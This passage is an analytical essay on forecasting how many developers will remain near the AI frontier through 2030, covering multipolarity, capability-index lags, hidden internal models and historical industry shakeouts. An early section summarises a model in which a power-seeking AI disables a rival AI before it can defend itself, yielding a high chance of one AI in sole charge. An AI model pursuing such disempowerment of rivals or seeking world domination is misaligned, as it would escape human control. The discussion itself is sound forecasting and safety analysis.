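# Will Several Developers Still Compete at the AI Frontier in 2030? How to Estimate the Probability

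## What the question asks and how to make it answerable

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model is among the most capable in the world at a given date. In December 2026 there are only a handful. Some could fail or merge, a government could take one over or shut it down, or one could pull so far ahead that the others no longer count as rivals. Any of these would be consolidation, a fall in the number of independent developers near the frontier. Forecasters have already tried to predict how many will remain, but their questions are worded so differently that the same future can be a yes for one and a no for another.

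*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, with its Muse models, and xAI, which makes Grok and has belonged to Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026, are behind them in the United States. China has many more developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan joined them with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The American leaders mostly sell access to models they don't release, while many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

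Even the current number of frontier competitors is disputed. Two days before Gul's article appeared, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI, after comparing their revenue, valuations and models. IBTimes Australia's October article, *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, lists four contenders and notes that none of them has defined winning. It could mean leading on a benchmark, earning the most revenue, or being built into the office software everyone uses.

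### Where "multipolar" comes from

International relations scholars call a system unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two (as in the Cold War), and multipolar if it has three or more. AI writers have borrowed these terms, but they count something other than great powers and rarely use "bipolar". On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Arnold and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that definition, a world with two developers is multipolar, and so is a world with one developer that doesn't want to take over or isn't able to.

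Much of this usage goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of a "singleton" in *What is a singleton?* (2006). He thought that a good singleton might solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers could not. Bostrom (2017), in *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, defines a singleton as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. The first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, might gain a decisive strategic advantage and could then form a singleton. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. How much superiority that takes depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve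 little now, and the power to destroy rivals may fall well short of the power to dominate them.

A lead need not be long to be decisive. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worked out when the first strategic, power-seeking AI could disable the second before the second had a defence in place. Suppose the second arrives a time L after the first, an attack takes a time A to plan and carry out, and a defence takes a time D. The first AI prevails if

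A < L + D

because the defender starts L late and then still needs D. In one example they let lags run to months while attacks and defences take days, and the probability of a unipolar outcome comes out at 92% or more. That figure follows from made-up inputs, and the model assumes autonomous AI systems that want to disempower one another permanently. But it has an awkward implication. Three companies could stay within four months of each other, which any market analyst would call close competition, and one company's AI could still end up in sole charge.

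Multipolarity is easier to forecast in a plainer sense, in which several independently controlled developers, or countries, are near the frontier and none is far ahead of the rest. Unipolar then means that one is far ahead of all the others. Neither term implies world domination, and a developer could lead by a year without holding a decisive strategic advantage.

### Companies and countries

The essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* applies the same vocabulary to nations. In one of its stories, a nuclear-armed state secretly reaches superintelligence first and uses its lead to become the hegemon. The number of companies that state started with plays little part in the story.

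Rivalry among companies and rivalry between countries can each exist without the other. If Washington merged the American labs into one national project and Chinese developers kept pace, the two countries would compete fiercely, but few separate American developers would be left. If every Chinese developer fell two years behind while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed level, customers would have three suppliers, but the United States would have no rival. Rivalry among companies depends on how good the third-best developer in the world is, while rivalry between countries depends on how good the best Chinese model is, whoever makes it. Gul argues that China has enough developers that one or two could make serious mistakes without China falling out of contention.

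### One world, several counts

*How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) asks for a count. It was posted on Metaculus, a website where volunteers compete to make accurate forecasts, and it defines a frontier lab by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a copy of a related question on the prediction market Manifold, shows which labs met this definition. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind qualified in April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified with roughly ten times more compute, though few people would now name Yandex or Hugging Face as contenders.

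A developer can use a lot of compute and still produce a disappointing model. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved yes on 28 May 2024. The best Chinese model that day, DeepSeek-V2, still scored lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than OpenAI's GPT-4 had at its release 14 months earlier. The ECI is a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks.

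A fixed compute threshold also becomes easier to meet every year. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to February 2025, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Counting the developers above that threshold would show more competitors even if one developer had moved far ahead of the rest. Outsiders also often cannot check whether a model meets the threshold, because developers often keep the training compute of frontier models secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) has the same problem when comparing countries. It measures the gap in training operations between the largest models of authoritarian and other countries, which doesn't show whether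 the two sides' models are equally good.

The forecasting company FutureSearch ranks models instead. Its paper *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* counts a developer as having a frontier model once it is in the top five on a recognised index. For a developer that releases nothing, credible reporting and independent expert assessment can replace a rank. This definition suits the paper's purpose of forecasting when particular start-ups will reach the frontier, but it fails as a measure of rivalry because a top five always has five members, however far ahead the first one is. The result also depends on whether the top five lists models or developers. On Epoch's scores at the start of August 2026, the five best models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but a ranking of developers by their best model also had Moonshot, Alibaba and Google in the top five.

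In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts to indicate on a slider how many actors would be able to build frontier systems in 2035. Zero stood for "two to three actors" and 100 for dozens. A world with exactly three well-matched rivals would score zero, the most concentrated result possible, but an economist worried about monopoly or a Bostrom reader worried about singletons would call it multipolar. Answers clustered towards the two ends, and Brandt and Segal suspect that respondents may have had different ideas of what diffusion means.

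Metaculus forecasters expected about six frontier labs by the end of 2025. A rule that counts the top five labs always gives five. At the end of 2025, three developers had a public model within six months of the best, which would put the CFR slider at zero.

Units also cause confusion when comparing countries. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the American lead had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March. At the end of that month, the best Chinese model was about eight months behind on the ECI. Both can be true because, when models improve this fast, a few per cent on a benchmark can take months to make up.

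### Three tests

Three tests turn the question into something that anyone with a table of scores can settle:

- The three-developer test: at every year-end through 2030, at least three separately controlled developers have a public model no more than six months behind the best.
- The two-developer test: the same, with at least two developers.
- The two-country test: at every year-end through 2030, developers based in at least two countries have a public model no more than twelve months behind the best.

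"Months behind" means the time since the best model first reached the score that a follower has now. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with an ECI score of 157.3. The best public model first reached that level on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so on 5 December Kimi K3 is nine months behind. The gap can be measured in more than one way because new models raise the top score in jumps. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three methods: dating the follower by the next frontier model above it, by the next one below it, or by smooth lines fitted to both sides. The tests use the model above, which gives the shortest gap and so makes followers look slightly closer to the frontier. Using the model below would put Kimi K3 ten months behind.

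Both thresholds are judgement calls. Six months is roughly twice the longest lead that any single model has held since GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts that lead, held by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. A six-month limit would be too strict to be interesting for countries, because Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. With a twelve-month limit, the question is whether the usual gap will persist.

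A lag measured in months doesn't show how large the capability gap is. From September 2024 the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year, so a six-month lag meant a gap of about seven points. Between early June and late November 2026 the best score rose by about 12 points, from 161.7 to about 174. A follower six months behind today therefore trails by much more capability than one six months behind in 2025, but both lags count the same in the tests.

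Epoch's scores and release dates also make it possible to run the conditions backwards.

| Date | Developers no more than six months behind | Second country no more than twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 1 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| 31 December 2024 | 6 (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI) | Yes |
| 31 December 2025 | 3 (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic) | Yes |
| 5 December 2026 | At least 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI), very probably also Google | Yes |

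(Microsoft gets in for 2024 with Phi-4, a small model that hardly anyone would have called a frontier system. An index can be wrong about marginal cases.)

The two-developer and two-country conditions hold today. Parekh reports Anthropic and OpenAI level at about 174, and Kimi K3 alone is enough to meet the condition for China. The three-developer condition depends on Google or another developer scoring above 161.7 now and above about 162.5 on 31 December. Google's best model in early August scored only 154.6, but Google has since released the Gemini 4 generation. *DAYJOB*, a results page from the data company Surge AI, ranks Gemini 4 Argon first on a test of spreadsheet reasoning with 38.3%, against 23.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.9% for GPT-6 Astra, both successors to the models that set the June bar. This is only one benchmark, while the index combines many, but it raises the probability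 of a pass to perhaps 90%.

### Awkward cases

Frontier companies own stakes in one another and in would-be challengers. FutureSearch mentions Nvidia's $5 billion investment in the start-up Safe Superintelligence and Google's stakes in two other new labs. A minority stake does not change the count. The 2023 Metaculus list likewise counted OpenAI and its largest outside investor, Microsoft, as two labs. Two developers are separately controlled unless one of them, or a common owner, can appoint most of the other's board or decide what it trains. If a government took over those decisions at two developers, they would count as one. This rule will miss some weakening of competition between a company and its shareholder, but detecting that would require access to their contracts.

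A merger lowers the count only if both parties were near the frontier. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, described in Tech Trenches' *Five Little Pigs*, did not lower it, because SpaceX had no frontier model. A developer must also have trained the underlying model itself, since anyone can take an open-weight model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* excludes such fine-tuned models too.

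A model counts as public from the first day ordinary customers can buy access to it or download it without individual approval, and it stays public through any interruption shorter than three months. Two releases in the summer of 2026 would be hard to classify without this rule. AINews (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 as a restricted preview for a small group of trusted partners, and Epoch dates its release to 9 July, so it counts from July. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A US government order then took it offline (Towards AI, *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*), but it came back at the start of July, so it counts throughout.

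The tests' worst weakness is that they exclude models a developer keeps to itself. OpenAI has an internal model that already beats the best one it sells, by the company's own measure of how well a model predicts text. The comparison stays fair if every leader holds back a few months of progress, but if one developer pulls far ahead and uses its best system only in-house, the public scores could look close for a year while the real gap widens. Relying on expert assessment, as FutureSearch does, would help in that case, but people would argue about which experts to believe. Anyone who thinks a hidden breakaway is likely would need to estimate its probability separately, because these tests can't be expected to detect it.

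Index makers also revise their indexes. Inkling, a model from the start-up Thinking Machines, first scored 41 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and now scores about 25 because the scale has changed. The ECI changes less, but Epoch AI fits all scores jointly, so new data can shift old values. GPT-5.2 Pro has a score of 155 on one Epoch page and between 152 and 153 on another. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* handles revisions by using the latest official scores and letting the person who settles the market adjust them. A test measured in months can more simply take every score and date from the same edition. Epoch needs at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, so the test should use the last edition published by 31 March of the following year.

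According to The Decoder, first place on the ECI changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it, and the median stay was about seven weeks. These changes don't affect the tests, which measure how far behind the followers are, but a short period in which one developer pulls well ahead can if it includes the check date. From 16 October to 18 November 2025, no company except OpenAI had a public model within six months of the best. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed by 0.13 points, on a score whose 90% interval was three points wide. Then Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic followed six days later, and the three-developer condition held again. Had the check fallen on 31 October, both developer tests would have failed on what may have been measurement noise. Year-end checks on point estimates are crude but easy to apply, and a forecaster can allow a few percentage points for a false failure.

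### From tests to probabilities

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If 30 industries once had three close rivals and 21 of them still had three four years later, the base rate of survival is 70%, which is a sensible starting point before considering what is peculiar to AI. The AI frontier's own history is too short to provide much of a base rate. The three-developer condition first held at the end of 2024 and has survived one full year and very probably a second. This is weak evidence of stability, because the condition would survive two years about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) even if the true chance of a breakdown were 30% a year.

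The annual hazard is the probability that a state which has lasted until now will end within the next year. Five year-ends remain in the window, but the first is less than four weeks away, so nearly all the uncertainty lies in the four years after it. With a constant hazard h, the chance of surviving all four is (1 − h)⁴, which is 81% for a hazard of 5%, 66% for 10%, and 41% for 20%. The formula can also be used in reverse to check an intuitive estimate. Someone who gives the three-developer test an 80% chance is implying a hazard of about 5.4% a year, and should be able to explain why it is that low. If the hazard varies, for example because the danger is greatest in 2028, the chance of surviving all four years is the product of each year's survival chance.

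The same arithmetic gives different probabilities for "through 2030" and "at the end of 2030." "Through 2030" requires a pass at every check, while "at the end of 2030" allows rivals to fall behind and catch up again, as they did recently. At the start of 2023, a forecast of three close developers at the end of 2025 would have come true, but a forecast of three at every year-end through 2025 would have failed at the first check, because OpenAI stood alone in December 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 10% a year and that a broken rivalry has a 30% chance of recovering in any year. The probability of passing every check is then 66%, and the probability of passing the last one is 78%. The tests use "through 2030," the stricter wording, because a developer could do a good deal with a year alone in front.

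Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them occur. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. If the three-developer test fails in 2028, a forecaster who gave it 70% may still have made a sensible estimate. People who forecast AI tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, had asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and concluded, well before any answers were known, that their intervals were probably too narrow. For a yes-or-no test, the equivalent mistake is a probability too close to 0% or 100%.

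## Measuring how close the rivals are

All three tests depend on the ECI and on a rule for converting its scores into months. Small changes to either can double or halve a measured gap.

### From benchmark results to a score

No single benchmark can rank models over several years. The tests that separated the models of 2023 are too easy now, and today's tests would have given most of those models close to zero. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, a technique that Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces to educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, every AI model has a capability C and every benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope a, which is high if scores climb quickly as models improve. The expected score is

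1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. Epoch AI fits all these values together, looking for the ones that best reproduce the known results. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

Because of this curve's shape, percentages are a poor guide to how far apart two models are. For example, models with ECI scores of 150 and 158 would score 98.2% and 99.6% on a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2. On another with the same slope but a difficulty of 155, they would score 27% and 65%. A follower can therefore appear level with the leader just because the test is too easy for both.

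The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores all other models relative to those two. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's "time horizon". METR, a research group, defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. If that relationship still holds, a model eight points ahead can manage tasks about three times as long.

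### From a score to months behind

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.60 in the results Epoch AI published in May, higher than any other open-weight model. The best model in October 2025, GPT-5 Pro, scored only about 150.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first model to score higher than Kimi K2.6, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days (five months) behind when it came out. By 28 May no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 191 days, a little over six months. The best model at that point, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 7.75 points ahead.

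Every lag drops when the follower releases a good model, then grows by a day each day until its next good release. A developer can therefore pass or fail a year-end check because of where it is in that cycle.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind. These two numbers seem inconsistent, because the best score had been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, and at that pace an eight-point gain takes six to seven months.

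Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. The scores are uncertain (the interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3), so Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every score each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model could count as level even if its actual score was lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to what the long-run pace implies.

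The three tests use actual scores and make no such allowance, so six months is the figure to compare with their limits. The pace has also changed. The best score has risen by about 12 points since early June, and at that rate a gain of eight points takes only about four months.

### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. No model has come close since. In Epoch AI's record, which goes up to June 2026, the next-longest leads are 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.The median lead of about seven weeks makes it sound as though nobody can stay in front. But when a company replaces its own best model, the count starts again from zero and the company has lost nothing. Joining up successive leaders from the same developer gives a very different picture:

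| Developer in first place | From | Until | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 2 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | 4 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Still first on 30 June 2026 | 201 | At least 4 |

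From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI had the best public model on all but 45 days.

Some of that dominance may be noise, because Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within 0.3 points of each other, with OpenAI's higher. In June Claude Fable 5 missed first place by 0.3 points. Revisions to the scores can also change who led and for how long. In the May scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of everything OpenAI had released by February, which would have given Google two more weeks in the lead, but in the next edition it was no longer ahead.

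A developer can also stay in first place for a long time with only a small lead. OpenAI first reached Fable 5's score only 47 days before Fable 5 came out.

OpenAI's run seems to have ended in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 6 August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the ECI in late November. Google's result is useful because Google was the doubtful third developer in this year's check. Leading an index built from nine evaluations is much stronger evidence than winning one test of spreadsheet reasoning, so the probability of a pass on 31 December rises from about 90% to about 95%.

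### Chinese and open-weight models

American companies have made every model that has led the ECI since 2023. Epoch AI compared each country's best model day by day, treating scores within one point as equal, and found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then more than eight months old.

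Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at only three months for nearly the same period, January 2023 to October 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet the Chinese lag is longer. One reason is that until mid-2024 the best open-weight models were often Meta's Llama models, which count toward the open-weight figure but not the Chinese one. Different rules for deciding when a model has caught up could explain some of the remaining difference.

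The most recent estimate is shorter. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first public closed model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index, another scale from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

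If the three-developer test used these scores instead of the ECI, Moonshot would comfortably count as a third developer, whatever Google did. Amazon would count too, but only until 9 December, when Ergo's lag passes six months. On the ECI, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 is nine months behind. The difference is partly due to the newer model and partly to the choice of index. At launch, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's count and four to five months behind on the ECI.

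### How the choice of test changes the gap

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is an even clearer case. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page that tracks open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matches it with GPT-5.4 and puts it 3.4 months behind. On the ECI, the lag is about twice as long, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed GLM-5.2's score almost seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

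The date of measurement can affect the measured gap as much as the choice of index. The same page gives its widest gap, 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks later. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, puts R1 about 4.3 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview. It dates the smallest gap on record to around the time of R1's release.

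The largest effect of any choice, also reported in that post, comes from whether developers can see the test questions. The post used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each one, it set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. The recent gap is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

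The obvious explanation is that some open-weight developers train their models on tasks similar to those in the public tests, or fail to remove leaked test questions from their data. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a milder version of this argument in his newsletter, Interconnects. He presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind the leaders, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this.

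The private figure may be unreliable too, because two problems would make the gap look too wide. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. *How far behind are open models* also mentions that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the post counts as private. These problems may explain part of the difference, but probably not a near doubling across eight benchmarks. The post speculates that the gap on real work is even wider.

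This leaves a smaller margin in the two-country test than the seven-month average suggests. If the figure from private tests is right, a Chinese developer could be ten months behind on a normal cycle, and a release delayed from December to March could then fail the check. The ECI mixes public and private tests, so its gaps should fall between the public and private figures.

Artificial Analysis has been moving towards private tests. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam that had become too easy, and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see. It released version 5 of its index in October. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index now gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. At least a fifth of the total depends on private tasks, mostly simulated office projects that run over several weeks.

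In July, Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the old version of the Intelligence Index. The same difference in capability could be many more points on harder tests, as in the example with the two made-up benchmarks, so a lag calculated from scores on both sides of the October revision would be unreliable. The Progress Index avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate, which makes it closely related to the ECI.

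Gaps also differ between skills, though less than one might expect. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, and the gap on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly at about seven. These gaps are close to the six months that the stricter rule gives for general ability.

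### Concentration by developer, country and revenue

Competition authorities measure rivalry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms score 3,333. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same HHI. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

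Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports an HHI of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about 20 firms with equal shares. Concentration is much higher when the same developers are grouped by country. The HHI is then about 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026, and the 2026 figure is equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares.

But both figures are based on shares of model releases, so they don't measure how many developers are within six months of the leader. The 2025 sample has 164 "frontier" models, 79 Chinese and 68 American, and each counts the same whether it was the best in the world or a year out of date. A developer that published six mediocre models would have six times the share of one that published a single excellent model. The country figure for 2026 is also provisional, since it covers just 23 models released by July.

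Weighting by use gives a third result. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,149 from July 2026 traffic on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models from many developers. That is equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, and the largest had 19% of the traffic. The traffic excludes direct use of ChatGPT and Claude, so it leaves out much of what the American leaders sell.

Shares of revenue would be different again, because prices differ so much. Chinese models handled about 66% of OpenRouter's activity that month and American models 33%. In April, Artificial Analysis had found three strong Chinese models priced at one-sixth to one-half as much as comparable closed ones. At those prices, the Chinese models' two-thirds of OpenRouter use would bring in roughly a quarter to a half of the revenue. In the market as a whole, two companies with 40% of revenue each would put the HHI at 3,200 or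 more, however many small rivals shared the rest. Revenue affects who can afford to train the next model, but a developer with a small share of it can still be only three months behind.

### What unreleased models hide

These figures all leave out models that the public can't use. Epoch AI's table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, but doesn't include a score for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compiled results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a large jump in the ability to write working attacks. Anthropic didn't offer ordinary customers a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, until June. If Mythos Preview was as good as Fable 5 overall, it would have beaten every public model released before GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April. In that case, Anthropic may have led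 for part of the 201 days when OpenAI was ahead among public models.

Something similar may have happened a year earlier. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Google's 22 days in first place fell within that period. The version OpenAI showed in December may have differed from the one it released, but quite possibly Google never had the best model in the world that spring.

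If each developer holds its models back for a steady length of time, the correction is simple:

actual lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the leader waits four months before releasing a model and the follower waits one. If the public lag is five months, the actual lag is eight, and the follower wrongly passes a six-month test. The known delays of two to four months are large compared with a six-month limit, and outsiders learn about them only when a company chooses to announce a model early.

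## How often several rivals have lasted in other fields

Other technologies have much longer records of rivalry than the AI frontier's two years. In most of them, the number of makers fell from many to two or three, which then remained for a decade or more.

To compare these fields, this section counts a firm as a leader if it develops the current product itself and sells it in volume. In cloud computing, search and phones, a leader also needs at least a tenth of the market, because almost anyone can set up a search engine or rent out servers.

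| Field | Leaders at year-end | What changed the number |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic chips | About 25 (2002), 4 (2014), 3 (2018), 3 (2026) | Cost of each new generation |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 5 (2006), 4 (2010), 3 (2013), 3 (2026) | Insolvencies, then a purchase |
| Hard drives | 6 (2006), 5 (2009), 3 (2012), 3 (2026) | Mergers |
| Large passenger jets, outside the Soviet bloc | 4 (1981), 3 (1984), 2 (1997), 2 (2026) | One exit, one merger |
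| Cloud computing | 2 (2017), 3 (2021), 3 (2026) | Google's growth |
| Web search, United States | 3 (2005), 2 (2010), 1 or 2 (2026) | Yahoo gave up its own engine |
| Smartphone operating systems | 4 (2010), 3 (2011), 2 (2012), 2 (2026) | Users and app makers left |

### How the others dropped out

GlobalFoundries was the last company to leave the race for the most advanced chips, in August 2018. GlobalFoundries (2018) presented this as a shift towards "differentiated offerings". IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* explains that too few customers wanted chips that advanced. Ten months earlier, executives had told the magazine that production would start by the end of 2018, and they were already installing the lithography machine for it. The company's exit left Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, which were still the only three in 2023, according to the Hoover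 Institution, and in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

In memory chips, price slumps drove the weaker firms out of business. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and was then bought by Micron. Hard-drive makers mostly sold their businesses to one another. Between 2009 and 2012, Toshiba took over Fujitsu's drive business, Seagate took over Samsung's and Western Digital took over Hitachi's. Among aircraft makers, Lockheed stopped building airliners after losing heavily on its TriStar, and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

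The search and phone markets changed faster. In July 2009 Yahoo agreed to let Microsoft's engine supply its results, although more Americans were searching with Yahoo than with Microsoft. Google now handles roughly nine in ten of the world's searches. BlackBerry and Nokia's Symbian were leading phone operating systems at the end of 2010, but not two years later. Their owners were still in business, but app developers had moved to the iPhone and Android.

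### Counting firms can hide a runaway leader

Chipmaking looks like one of the stablest cases in the table, but the three survivors have not been close. Bits&Chips' *the wars at the leading edge have begun* compared the chips that Intel and TSMC planned to start making within about a year of each other, and reported that TSMC's would probably pack in 1.5 times as many transistors per area. Chang (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*, describes a gap that is still growing. TSMC had 75% of the market for making other companies' chips in the third quarter of 2026 and Samsung about 6.4%, as Lahiri (2026) reports in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*

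The three-developer test is stricter than a count of surviving companies. For years, leading-edge chipmaking has had fewer than three rivals by any standard close to the test's six-month one.

### Where states pay to stay in

Governments continue programmes that a company would close. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Britain, France and China had tested theirs by 1964, and nine countries have them today. South Africa is the only country that built its own bombs and gave them up, and no rival forced it to.

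Space launch has the same pattern. Around a dozen states have put a satellite into orbit on their own rocket, and few have stopped for good. Britain did, after a single success in 1971. SpaceX now carries out about half of all orbital launches, at prices others struggle to match, but this hasn't driven the other space powers out. When Europe retired its old rocket before the new one was ready, European governments paid SpaceX to launch their navigation satellites. They also agreed to subsidise the new rocket, Ariane 6, with up to €340 million a year.

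Paying to stay in a race doesn't guarantee keeping up. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States and its first two-stage hydrogen bomb about three years after. It would have failed the equivalent of the two-country test both times with a twelve-month limit. The delays were tolerable because an older bomb still deters an attack. It is much less clear that a year-old AI model would be as useful to a government.

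So these cases are strong evidence that China and the United States will both still be building advanced AI in 2030, but only weak evidence that the gap will stay below a year. Chinese firms are the main newcomers in several of the fields in the table. SMIC has about 5% of the chipmaking market that TSMC dominates, CXMT sells computer memory, and Comac has been delivering a large passenger jet since 2022. All three have state backing and trail the leaders technically.

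### Why industries shake out

Economists call a sharp fall in the number of firms a shakeout. The best-known account, Steven Klepper's *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001), tracked every American carmaker from 1895 to 1966. The number of carmakers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941, a net loss of about 10% a year, even though the market for cars had grown strongly. After 1930, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together made over 80% of the cars.

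In his model, a firm's profit in each period is

(p − c + a·g(r)) × q − r − m(Δq)

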